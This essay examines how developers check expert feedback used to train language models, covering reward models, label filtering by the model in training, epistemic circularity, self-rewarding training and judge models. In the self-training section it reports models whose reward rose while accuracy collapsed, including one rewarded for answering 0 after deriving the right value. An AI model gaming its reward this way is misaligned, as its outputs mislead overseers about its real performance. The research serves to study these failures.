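# Checking the Quality of Expert Feedback Used to Train AI: Circular Model Grading, Regress of Human Reviewers, and What Can Anchor Them

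## How expert feedback is collected, and why checking it is hard

Expert feedback consists of judgements that qualified people make about an AI model's answers. They may judge which of two answers is better, how good an answer is, or where it goes wrong. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, buy these judgements from physicians, tax lawyers, mathematicians and other specialists, and use them to change how the models answer. These specialists are called expert annotators. They differ in skill and care, so a company needs a way to tell good judgements from bad ones. Most of the usual methods do not work in a field with few specialists and no list of right answers.

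Suppose a developer wants a model to answer questions about a rare disease, and only twelve specialists are qualified to judge the answers. Each task shows a specialist two answers from the model, one better than the other. A typical specialist picks the better answer on 90% of pairs. The model in training, which the feedback is meant to improve, picks it on 70% of pairs when asked to choose. The developer would like to know these two percentages but doesn't.

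### From a judgement to a reward

Annotators can write model answers, give scores or write critiques, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that they usually read a question and two answers and pick one. Many interfaces offer a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes early work with an eight-point scale in which the developers reduced each rating to a win or loss before training. He also points out that the winning answer is often incorrect. Both answers may be wrong, in which case the label records only which was less wrong.

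Specialists also write rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a tool that breaks a judgement of quality into explicit criteria that a grader can check one at a time. In a template for science questions that Lambert reprints, each criterion is worth one to five points, and a common mistake loses one or two. A rubric for the rare disease might give five points for naming the test that confirms the diagnosis and deduct two for recommending a drug that these patients cannot tolerate. A judge model, a language model that grades work, can then apply the rubric to thousands of answers that no specialist reads.

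*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes one such arrangement, for a model that rewrites search queries. Specialists grade a fixed sample once, and the developers turn those grades into a rubric of weighted criteria. They use the rubric in training only if it ranks sample outputs in the order the specialists preferred and its scores correlate with separate human labels of search quality. Passing the first test shows that the rubric reproduces the specialists' judgments, but not that those judgments were right.

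A written critique contains more information than a score. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained small models to write short stories and research plans, with a stronger model standing in for the human expert. Scoring models trained on the expert's full written reasoning were much more robust than those trained only on its scores. A mistaken critique presumably passes on the expert's bad reasons as well as the bad verdict.

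Whatever its form, much of this feedback reaches the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a question and an answer and returns a single number estimating how much people would like the answer. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the language model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. In this last step, the reward model takes the place of all twelve specialists. Because it was trained on their feedback, it counts here as part of the model in training.

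The standard way to fit a reward model is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and turns the results of pairwise contests into ratings. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a judge picks A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

The probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen, and if they differ by 2.2, the higher-scoring option has a 90% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible.

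The formula also gives the effect of a wrong label. Each new label pushes on the gap with a force of one minus the probability that the reward model gave the recorded choice. If the model already gives the better answer a 90% chance, a correct label widens the gap with a force of 0.1 and a wrong one narrows it with a force of 0.9, so nine correct labels and one wrong one cancel out. Over many similar pairs, annotators who are right 90% of the time therefore hold the gap at about 2.2. It settles near 1.4 if they are right 80% of the time, near 0.85 at 70%, and at zero if they choose at random.

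Scattered mistakes therefore weaken the reward without reversing it. But if most of the labels for one kind of question are wrong, the worse answer gets the higher score, and the last step of RLHF trains the language model to produce it.

Errors in feedback do more harm in real training than in this calculation, because real datasets are finite and a large model can memorise the errors in them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes this tendency. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) cites a result by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% rise in the rate of flipped preferences can lead to a 30% fall in the trained model's win rate, which is how often its answers beat a rival's.

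The share of labels that are wrong in practice is uncertain. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, cite noise above 20% in many preference datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates 39% for HH-RLHF, a widely used public set of human comparisons. That estimate comes from software that flags labels at odds with a model's predictions, so it will have counted some reasonable but unusual choices as errors.

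### What changes when few people are qualified

In mathematics and programming, a developer can often check answers without human judgement, since a program can compare the final answer with a key or run the code against tests. A question about how to manage a rare disease has no answer key. The patient's later health might show whether an answer was right, but only for that patient and after years.

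Experts are also in short supply. Chen and colleagues list rubric-based tests that drew on 262 physicians, 182 professionals and 38 experts, but these tests covered broad areas such as medicine, law and finance. A rare disease may have only about a dozen experts. Even in fields with far more people, such as coding, buyers must book annotators weeks ahead, according to Lambert. Lambert also estimates that an ordinary human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten.

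Specialist work takes longer. Ye and Benton highlight cases where only a small group can supervise a model well, or where fully evaluating each output takes prohibitively long. If a pair of answers about the rare disease takes an hour to judge, and a thousand pairs are split among the twelve specialists, each would spend about 83 hours, or two working weeks. If all twelve judged every pair so that their judgments could be compared, each would spend a thousand hours, roughly half a year of full-time work, on top of treating patients.

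An engineer who buys labels for cat photographs can check them by looking at the photographs, but learns very little from reading expert judgements on enzyme replacement therapy. The engineer can still observe whether the model improves. Lambert describes a typical six-week contract for preference data, with weekly deliveries, in which the team hopes to see a visibly better model by the fourth or fifth week. This improvement is weak evidence about any one annotator, since training mixes everyone's labels together. Liu and colleagues call the finished model's performance an aggregate, delayed and noisy proxy for an individual annotator's effort. Faults are even harder to trace because, according to *REALM* (2026), most pipelines take a majority vote before training and discard the record of who gave which answer.

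The usual way to check quality in commercial annotation is to have an expert inspect a sample of each annotator's work, a method Liu and colleagues call the workhorse of the industry. This makes sense for crowd workers, but when the annotators are themselves the experts, the developer has no obvious person to review the sample.

### Carelessness, lack of skill and the defensible minority

Feedback can be poor for at least three different reasons, and a check that works against one may do nothing about the next.

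Carelessness is the simplest problem. Liu and colleagues assume that annotators have no bad intentions but get tired and, if nobody is monitoring them, start guessing to save effort. In their model, an annotator gives each pair either full attention or none, in which case the label is a coin flip. In the rare disease example, a specialist who is right 90% of the time when paying attention drops to about 77% if she guesses on a third of the pairs, or 80% if she guesses on a quarter. Her errors follow no pattern, so if the developer repeats a pair unannounced a month later, she may well choose differently. Liu and colleagues propose self-consistency monitoring, which relies on this inconsistency.

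Lack of skill produces a different pattern of errors. A second specialist might pay full attention but have learned an outdated rule about one presentation of the disease, which appears in one pair out of nine. If he gets all of those pairs wrong and 90% of the rest right, his overall accuracy is also 80%. But he makes the same mistake when he sees the same pair again, so he scores well on a test of consistency. To find his error, the developer needs pairs of that kind with a known right answer, or a colleague who knows the newer rule. His labels are also more dangerous to train on. The first specialist's labels slightly shrink the gap in scores between good and bad answers everywhere, whereas his, if he judges most of the pairs with that presentation, cause the worse answers in those pairs to score higher.

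A whole field can share a weakness of this sort. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeller may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong, and specialist training doesn't make a person immune to that. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are high in noise and low in bias. That seems a reasonable assumption for a large and varied workforce, but it is less safe for twelve people who may have trained in the same few clinics and read the same few papers. They can make a shared error, in which several graders make the same mistake for the same reason.

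In the third case, which is hardly a fault, a competent, attentive specialist may hold a minority view that she can defend. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 model responses to people with mental health problems. After calibration, all three used the same rubric to score eight aspects of each response. Their agreement was very poor, between 0.09 and 0.30 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is the customary minimum. They disagreed most over suicide and self-harm, where one would most want them to agree.

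Each psychiatrist's ratings leaned steadily in one direction, which did not look like fatigue. Average gaps reached 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and in interviews each psychiatrist explained their ratings coherently. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave weight to cultural context. If one of them gives a response a five and another gives it a one, the average is a three that neither would defend. Three raters are too few to show how common this is across medicine, and they were judging isolated text with no patient in front of them. Jafari and colleagues present the study as an existence proof, and it is convincing as one.

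A developer who compares annotators with one another, or tests them on questions whose official answers came from the majority, will mark the dissenting psychiatrist as unreliable. Asking her to judge the same response twice will show that she is consistent, but so was the specialist with the outdated rule. The two differ in the quality of their reasons, and judging those reasons requires someone who knows the field. The running example leaves this difficulty out by stipulating that one answer in each pair is better, an assumption that doesn't hold for much specialist work.

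### A circle, a regress or a stopping point

A check on a grader can rest on only three things. The first is the grader itself, or something that learned from the grader, as when a developer scores the specialists with a reward model built from their own labels, which makes the check circular. The second is another grader. *Thomson* (2026) recommends that a neutral quality-check expert decide when two annotators cannot settle a disagreement, and some data companies reportedly pay contractors to review other contractors. The second grader may also be wrong and needs checking in turn, which begins a regress. The third is a trusted judgement, meaning a verdict that the developer accepts without further checking, which ends the chain of checks.

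The choice is an old one. Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, a handbook of Greek scepticism from the late second century, lists infinite regress, bare assumption and circular reasoning among the ways an attempted proof can fail. Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, illustrated the puzzle with sorting apples. We need a reliable method to pick out the good ones, but to know that the method is reliable we must already be able to recognise some good apples. He preferred to start from particular cases that we plainly know and work out the methods from those, though he admitted that none of the available solutions is appealing.

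In a group of twelve people, if a new specialist checks each checker, nobody is left to check the twelfth. The developer must either accept her judgments unchecked or have one of the other eleven grade her, which makes the checking circular. Adding a judge model does not obviously extend this chain of review, because developers validate such models against expert labels, and *Thomson* points out that if the experts are inconsistent, the validation is unreliable however well the judge is designed.

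## When the model in training grades the experts who teach it

The model in training is the cheapest grader a developer can use. It can check every label from the twelve specialists overnight without taking up their time. But the developer hired the specialists because the model's judgement was not good enough, and this check relies on that same judgement to decide which of their labels to trust.

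### How the filtering loop works

In the usual version, a developer fits a reward model to the experts' labels and then uses it to score both answers in every pair. The developer keeps the label if the expert's choice scores higher, and otherwise deletes it, gives it less weight in training, or flips it to prefer the rejected answer. The developer then fits a new reward model to the cleaned labels and can repeat the process.

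A model can find mistakes in the labels it learned from because it learns patterns across many of them. Suppose a hundred similar pairs of answers each contain one that names the confirming test for the disease, and the specialists prefer that answer in ninety pairs. The reward model will probably score it higher in all hundred, so its scores will disagree with the other ten labels. Some of those ten will be mistakes, but in others the specialist may have noticed that the test was wrong for that patient.

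Researchers first used this idea on ordinary classification data. The method in *Confident Learning* (2019) hides part of the data, trains a model on the rest and has it predict the hidden labels, which it cannot have memorised. The method flags a label when the model is more confident in some other category than it usually is for examples of that category. It found errors in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that anyone can check by looking. But even with pictures, the method doesn't always match human judgement. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors the method flagged in CIFAR-10, another photograph collection, did not match the errors people recognised.

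Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to preference data in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different random order. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was below zero for about a quarter of the pairs, which means the models scored the rejected answer higher on average, even after training on the original labels. The labels on the fifth of pairs with the lowest averages made reward models worse, and flipping those labels improved the models.

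To check whether the suspect labels were wrong, the team had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, judge a separate set of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the reward models' scores most strongly supported that label, but on only 16.4% of the 500 where they most strongly contradicted it. This is good evidence that the filter found real mistakes. Mistakes were also common in this data, since the crowd workers who labelled it agreed with researchers at Anthropic, which collected it, on only about 63% of pairs. And most of the questions were everyday ones that GPT-4 could judge competently. A developer with twelve specialists in a rare disease has better labels, but no outside model competent to check them.

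Later comparisons have found less benefit from filters of this sort. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested thirteen ways of cleaning four preference datasets. They trained the same language model on each cleaned version and used a separate reward model to score its answers. One method trained eight reward models on a dataset and used them to choose which labels to remove from it. This raised the average score on HH-RLHF from 6.00 to 6.33, barely changed it on a second dataset, raised it slightly on a third and lowered it on the fourth, even though Yeh and Li chose the most favourable cut-off each time. Flipping the suspect labels instead of removing them lowered the score on three of the four. Another method used six reward models built by other groups and removed the labels that most of them disagreed with. It did better on every dataset and reached 7.29 on HH-RLHF. Since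 all the scores came from a model, part of this advantage may come from the six models rating answers in similar ways to the scoring model.

### What the filter keeps and what it removes

In the rare disease example, the specialists pick the better answer on 90% of pairs and the model on 70%. If their mistakes are independent, meaning the model is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the specialist is, then both are right on 63% of pairs and both are wrong on 3%. The filter keeps the labels where they agree, which is 660 out of 1,000. Of those, 630 are right, so the filter appears to improve the labels' accuracy from 90% to 95.5%.

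Of the 340 labels the filter removed, 270 (79%) were correct. The developer most needed these 270 because they corrected the model's mistakes. The model was wrong on 300 of the 1,000 pairs, and the only labels left for those pairs are the 30 in which the specialists made the same mistake. All 660 surviving labels match choices the model had already made, so training on them can make the model more confident in those choices but does not directly train it to change any of them.

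Flipping goes further and removes the specialists' input from the data. After the developer reverses every label that differs from the model's choice, all 1,000 labels match the model's choices, and 70% of them are correct.

The model's mistakes are also unlikely to be independent of the specialists' mistakes, because both learned from the same textbooks and papers. In the worst case, the model makes every mistake the specialists make, plus others of its own. Specialist and model are then both right on 70% of pairs and both wrong on 10%. The filter keeps those 800 labels and removes the other 200, all of which were correct, so the share of correct labels falls from 90% to 87.5%. With these accuracies, the filter stops helping once the model shares three-quarters of the specialists' mistakes.

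But the filter can work when the reward model is more accurate than the people who trained it, which can happen because scattered mistakes cancel out over many similar pairs. Suppose the model is right on 95% of pairs and the specialists on 85%, again with independent mistakes. They disagree on 185 pairs out of 1,000, and the specialist is wrong on 77% of those. Dropping those pairs raises the accuracy of the labels from 85% to 99%. Flipping the specialists' labels on them instead would raise it to 95% without losing any pairs.

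| Accuracy and errors | Labels kept, of 1,000 | Share of kept labels that are right | Share of removed labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 90%, model 70%, independent errors | 660 | 95.5% | 79% |
| Expert 90%, model 70%, model shares every expert error | 800 | 87.5% | 100% |
| Expert 85%, model 95%, independent errors | 815 | 99.1% | 23% |

A developer who knew both accuracies could read off whether to filter. The loop itself only gives the rate of agreement. If e is the expert's accuracy, m is the model's and their mistakes are independent, then

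$$\text{agreement} = em + (1-e)(1-m)$$

Swapping the expert's accuracy (e) and the model's accuracy (m) doesn't change how often they agree. An expert who is 90% accurate and a model that is 70% accurate agree on 66% of pairs, and so do a 70% accurate expert and a 90% accurate model. The developer sees the same agreement rate in both cases, even though the expert is right in 79% of the disagreements in the first case and the model is right in 79% of them in the second.

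*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* gives noise estimates ranging from 1.4% for one public preference dataset to 47.8% for another, SHP. A model that disagrees with 48% of the labels matches them only slightly more often than chance. That could mean the labels are very poor, or that the model learned little about what these annotators wanted. The paper also reports more disagreement on complex or ambiguous questions, which suggests that a filter will remove a disproportionate share of the hard cases.

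Human checks can separate good filters from bad ones even when both work as designed. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a filter that kept preference labels when reward models agreed with them and flipped others. People agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones. When the developers used an ordinary baseline reward model instead, people agreed with 69% of the kept labels and 57% of the flipped ones, so nearly half of its corrections were mistakes by human standards.

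Even a helpful filter discards some good labels. In *PADMÉ* (2026), judge models filtered computer-generated preference labels, and the share that matched the majority of three human annotators rose from 73.3% to 84.6%. But the annotators supported the labels on 14 of the 36 pairs that one filter rejected. Such errors waste more when the labels come from experts, because a specialist may have spent an hour on one label for a rare disease, whereas a developer can replace a computer-generated label for pennies.

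### Scoring a person by agreement with the model

A developer might use the same comparison to grade the annotators and decide whom to keep. If the model is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the experts' mistakes, an expert who is right 90% of the time scores 66%, and a perfect expert scores 70%. Someone who asks the model for its choice and pastes it in scores 100%, even though only 70% of those labels are correct.

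These scores also hide real differences between honest annotators. The tired specialist from the earlier example, who is 80% accurate, scores 62%, just four points below her careful colleague. If each specialist judges 83 pairs, chance alone typically moves a score by about five points, so the developer could not tell the two apart.

The ranking can reverse when the model shares an expert's error. Suppose the model learned from old textbooks the same outdated rule that the specialist uses. He is also right on 80% of pairs, and the model is right on 70%. If both get every pair with that presentation of the disease wrong, he agrees with the model on 76% of pairs. A colleague who knows the newer rule and is right on 90% of pairs of every kind agrees with the model on 66%. A developer who pays bonuses for high scores would reward the outdated specialist and might let the better one go.

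The comparison is still useful for choosing which pairs to review, provided someone other than the model decides who was right. The 340 disagreements in the example include all 270 pairs on which a correct label would change the model's choice, and 70 of the specialists' 100 mistakes.

### The fuel gauge and the dipstick

Philosophers have long studied arguments like this. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid compared using reason to prove that reason is reliable with asking a man whether he is honest. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, gave the problem its modern name. He asked how we could show that sense perception is reliable. Checking its track record requires using perception again. Suppose you see a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and I go and look and find it there. Even if we repeated this for a large sample and found that 97% of your beliefs were true, I would have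 used my own perception to check yours. A camera would not help, because someone has to look at the photograph.

The argument's conclusion is not among its premises, so Alston did not call it logically circular. He called it epistemically circular, because anyone who uses it must already trust perception to accept the premises. He thought it could still support its conclusion if people can be justified in trusting what they see without first proving that their eyes are reliable, since the premises would then be justified. But it cannot rationally persuade someone who really doubts perception. In a later passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes, Alston conceded that the same could be said for crystal balls. If gazing into one is reliable, then a record compiled by gazing will show that it is, so this kind of argument does not separate trustworthy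 methods from worthless ones.

Jonathan Vogel's fuel gauge example, from 2000, shows what seems wrong. Roxanne has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable, although it is. She reads "full" on the gauge, concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After many days of this, without ever looking in the tank, she has a perfect record and concludes that the gauge is reliable. Vogel called this bootstrapping and used it against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Each of Roxanne's steps meets that standard, yet she has obviously learned nothing about the gauge.

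Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, argues that Roxanne's check fails because no reading could count against the gauge. She knows before she starts that she will take every reading to match the tank. He argues that a no-lose investigation like this, which cannot undermine a conclusion, cannot support it either. A developer runs the same kind of investigation when it filters labels by agreement with the model and then reports how often the model agrees with the labels that remain, a figure that will be near 100% however bad the model is.

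Unlike Roxanne, the developer has an independent check. The specialists' labels can test the model as a dipstick tests a fuel gauge, because specialists can examine the matter without the model and, before filtering, could disagree with it on any number of pairs. The loop then discards every label that disagrees with the model.

Even Alston's tolerant view offers the developer little support. He was discussing what he called basic sources of belief, such as perception and memory, which we cannot check independently, and a language model is not one of these. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the possibility that circular arguments cannot restore trust in a source once we have a reason to doubt it. The developer had such a reason from the start, since the model's mistakes were why it sought expert feedback.

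### What happens when a model trains on its own judgement

Several groups have removed human labels altogether and let a model supply its own rewards, which is also the result of a filter that flips every label the model disagrees with. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 2 70B write several answers to each instruction and then grade them itself. They trained it towards the answers it had graded higher and repeated this for three rounds. Both its answers and its grading improved. The final version beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard on which another language model picks the better answer. So a model can improve by training on its own grades, at least as judged by another model. However, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that the existing methods of this kind did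 poorly on mathematics.

Mathematics makes a better test, because researchers can hide the right answers from the model and use them afterwards to check what it learned. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, competition problems and had it write 32 solutions to each. They treated the most common final answer as correct, giving each solution a reward of one if it reached that answer and zero otherwise. For comparison, they trained the same model with the true answers.

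At first the two methods were almost equally good. Accuracy on new problems roughly doubled, and on two of the three training sets the self-rewarded model matched the peak performance of the model trained on true answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it improved for 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, its reward rising sharply as its accuracy fell. The researchers found that its outputs had become near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

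*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes another model, which was trained by majority vote on science questions. When asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, the model worked out the correct amount, 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right result for a question about a spinning wheel, then answered 0. The model received a perfect reward because its repeated answers all matched.

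*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) partly explains this with a proof. If a model is rewarded for matching its own most likely answer to a question, training pushes the probability of that answer towards 100%, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. Training rewards the wrong answer because it is the most common, so the model gives it more and more often until it gives no other. On questions where the right answer is the most common at the start, the same process removes the model's occasional errors. This explains both the early gains and their limit, but not why a model would give the same answer to every question.

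Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this collapse to interactions between problems. All the problems share the model's parameters, so a change that makes an answer more likely on one problem makes it slightly more likely on others. With few problems these effects stay small, but above a critical number they reinforce one another and push the whole model towards a single answer. In Ding's mathematical model, that number is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the strength of the connection between problems, so when the connection is twice as strong, about a quarter as many problems are enough to cause collapse. In a small trained network, removing the shared direction of change prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory also fits a puzzling result from the earlier experiments, in which Shafayat and colleagues saw no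 fall in accuracy when they trained on only 30 problems. It predicts that models that start out confident won't collapse, though they can still be wrong.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when this kind of training works as unsettled, and studies it across whole batches of problems. Wrong votes mostly cancel out when they push the model in unrelated directions, but they add up when they push it partly in the same direction. The tired specialist's errors differed in the same way from those of the specialist with the outdated rule.

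The remedies that work best tend to bring in something from outside the current model. Shafayat and colleagues got stable training, with results about as good, by taking all the majority votes from the original model and keeping them fixed. Training on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse. Otherwise they needed true answers to 1% of the problems, about 174, to know when to stop. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes a system that obtains true answers to selected problems during training, and an idealised rule for choosing those problems greatly reduced collapse. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) uses a second model to avoid self-reward, which it calls "fundamentally self-referential". In the rare disease example, 1% of the 1,000 pairs would be ten. Even with trusted answers to all ten, the developer could measure the model's accuracy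 only to within about 14 percentage points either way, which is too coarse to show when it began to fall.

### The strongest case for a model's own labels

The best results without human labels come from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). Its method searches for a set of labels that fit together across thousands of questions, rather than rewarding a model for repeating itself on one question at a time. It uses a model trained only to predict text. The search starts from about eight random labels. It then picks an example, has the model predict its label from all the others, repairs simple contradictions (such as calling A better than B and also B better than A), and usually keeps the change if the whole set becomes more predictable. A set scores well if one idea, such as truth or helpfulness, explains all its labels.

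They then trained models on these labels and compared them with models trained on correct answers or human labels. The method reached 77.0% accuracy on checking solutions to school mathematics problems, against 78.1% for training on correct answers. On common misconceptions, it reached 90.9%, against 92.0%. On choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, it reached 68.0%, against 65.5% for training on ordinary crowd labels. They were suspicious enough of the results to rerun the experiments with the answers deleted from the files.

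Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, without human preference labels. On average it matched a counterpart whose reward model was trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. They suspect that the human labels were better in those two subjects. That would fit the case for using experts, who have the most to add where careful people can work out the right answer. A production reward model scored the assistants, so the comparison depends on another model's judgement.

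The result answers a crude version of the circularity objection. A model can have better judgement than its answers to direct questions show, and its own labels can bring that judgement out. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) suggests where the information comes from. The search uses no labels, but the process is only partly unsupervised because it draws on the enormous amount of human writing the model was trained on. That writing contains far more about school mathematics than about a disease with only twelve specialists.

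To show this limit, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then tested whether the method could tell which of two poems that person would prefer. It did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The method can fail on specialist knowledge for a similar reason. If specialists changed their view of one presentation last year, the older view may still fit best with the text the model was trained on, and a search for consistent labels will then find that older view. Wen and colleagues say that people would still have to check whether the model interprets its instructions as intended.

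Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested related methods under harder conditions, including a version of this one that takes less compute. One test used political statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. The prompt asked about accuracy, but most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning, the more salient feature. In another test, nearly all the training examples were of one kind, as when 99% of a set of computer commands are safe and the developer wants to find the malicious ones. Expert feedback is similarly lopsided because most labels are right and the developer is looking for the wrong ones.

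They also mixed mathematics problems with political claims that have no correct answer, to test whether the methods would assign high confidence to the mathematics and low confidence to the politics. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining several helped only partly. The mixed test is the closest to the case of the three psychiatrists, who disagreed for reasons each could defend. A developer using the model to grade them would need it to identify that some of their disagreements have no single right answer, and its confidence does not reliably indicate when this is so.

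## Using a different model, or a model that checks the checker

A developer can have a model other than the one in training grade the labels. A judge model from another company was not trained on the twelve specialists' labels, so it does not grade them by a standard it learned from them, as the filtering loop does. But the judge must be accurate enough about the disease to tell good judgements from bad ones, or it will reject good labels more or less at random. Its mistakes must also differ from those of the model in training, or it will reject the labels that would have corrected that model's mistakes.

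### Does the judge know the field?

The clearest evidence on how a judge's knowledge affects its grading comes from *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), which used mainly finance questions. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a popular test of chatbots, collected answers from six language models, and had three experts mark each answer right or wrong. Five of the models then judged the answers. The team compared each judge's verdicts with the experts', separating the questions the judge could answer itself from those it could not.

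When GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer out of two, its agreement with the experts was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on the others, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance). When it first wrote its own answer to use as a reference, agreement rose to 0.86 on the questions it could answer and fell to 0.16 on the others. With an expert's answer as the reference, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The questions GPT-4o failed were probably also harder to grade, but the expert's answer closed most of the gap, so its low agreement on them came mainly from not knowing the answer.

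The reference has to be correct, but an expert doesn't have to write it. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, judges did nearly as well with its human-verified answers as with human-written references (0.61 overall, against 0.69). They did worse with references containing a deliberate error than with no reference (0.21 against 0.46), so unverified references are risky. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 references GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

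Current models could answer many of the questions that GPT-4o failed, but developers now pay specialists for the questions that current models fail. A developer has little need for a specialist's label on a question about the rare disease if the judge can already answer it. Otherwise, the judge needs a reference answer that a specialist has written or checked. One such answer can help the judge grade many labels on the same question, which may save specialists' time, but the grading then depends on trusting the person who approved the answer.

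There is less evidence in medicine and mental health. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of answers to 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, where a coin flip would give 50%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert added four percentage points, or one question in 25, in each field. With so few questions, the gaps between GPT-4's agreement rates and the experts' could be due to chance.

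The written explanations are more informative. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told people what condition they probably had from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such dangers and focused on whether an answer had followed the instructions. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the psychologists worried that too much detail would overwhelm a client.

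A developer can supply some of the missing knowledge as text. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three judge models the same outputs to check, with and without the material the outputs were supposed to be consistent with. In one example, a system retrieved three passages about building costs and then answered that they did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this answer flagged no error in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged that the first one gave a price range.

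On a large set of claims that people had already labelled, the judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source (0.5 is chance) and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but every judge with the source easily beat any judge without it. Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho. Most of the numerical predictions they recorded in advance failed, so their measurements deserve more trust than their theory.

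Giving the judge a reference answer can also backfire. It helped on questions with a single right answer. But on news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the precision gained from giving the judge the article. The judge presumably marked summaries down for differing from the reference. Specialists' critiques are similar, since two good critiques of the same answer may mention different faults. A developer who grades critiques against a single reference critique may therefore penalise a specialist for noticing something the reference's writer missed.

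For the rare disease, it would be useful to give the judge the patient's record and the latest papers. The judge might then catch the specialist with the outdated rule, if someone has published the newer one. But the prompt can't include what a specialist has learned from treating forty patients and never written down.

### Does it make different mistakes?

Even a knowledgeable judge is little use if it fails where the model in training fails. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake about a true-or-false claim. It works equally well for picking the better of two answers. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

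$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors.

Suppose the developer of the rare disease model finds a judge that picks the better answer on 80% of pairs. As before, the model in training makes 300 mistakes on 1,000 pairs, and the specialists' labels correct 270 of them, assuming the specialists' mistakes are independent of both models. The developer keeps only the labels that match the judge's choice. The table shows how many of these 270 corrections remain.

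| Grader | Pairs on which grader and model are both wrong | Grader's accuracy on the model's 300 mistakes | Corrections kept, of 270 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with independent mistakes | 60 | 80% | 216 |
| Judge, correlation 0.26 | 108 | 64% | 173 |
| Judge, correlation 0.36 | 126 | 58% | 157 |
| Judge whose mistakes are all ones the model makes | 200 | 33% | 90 |
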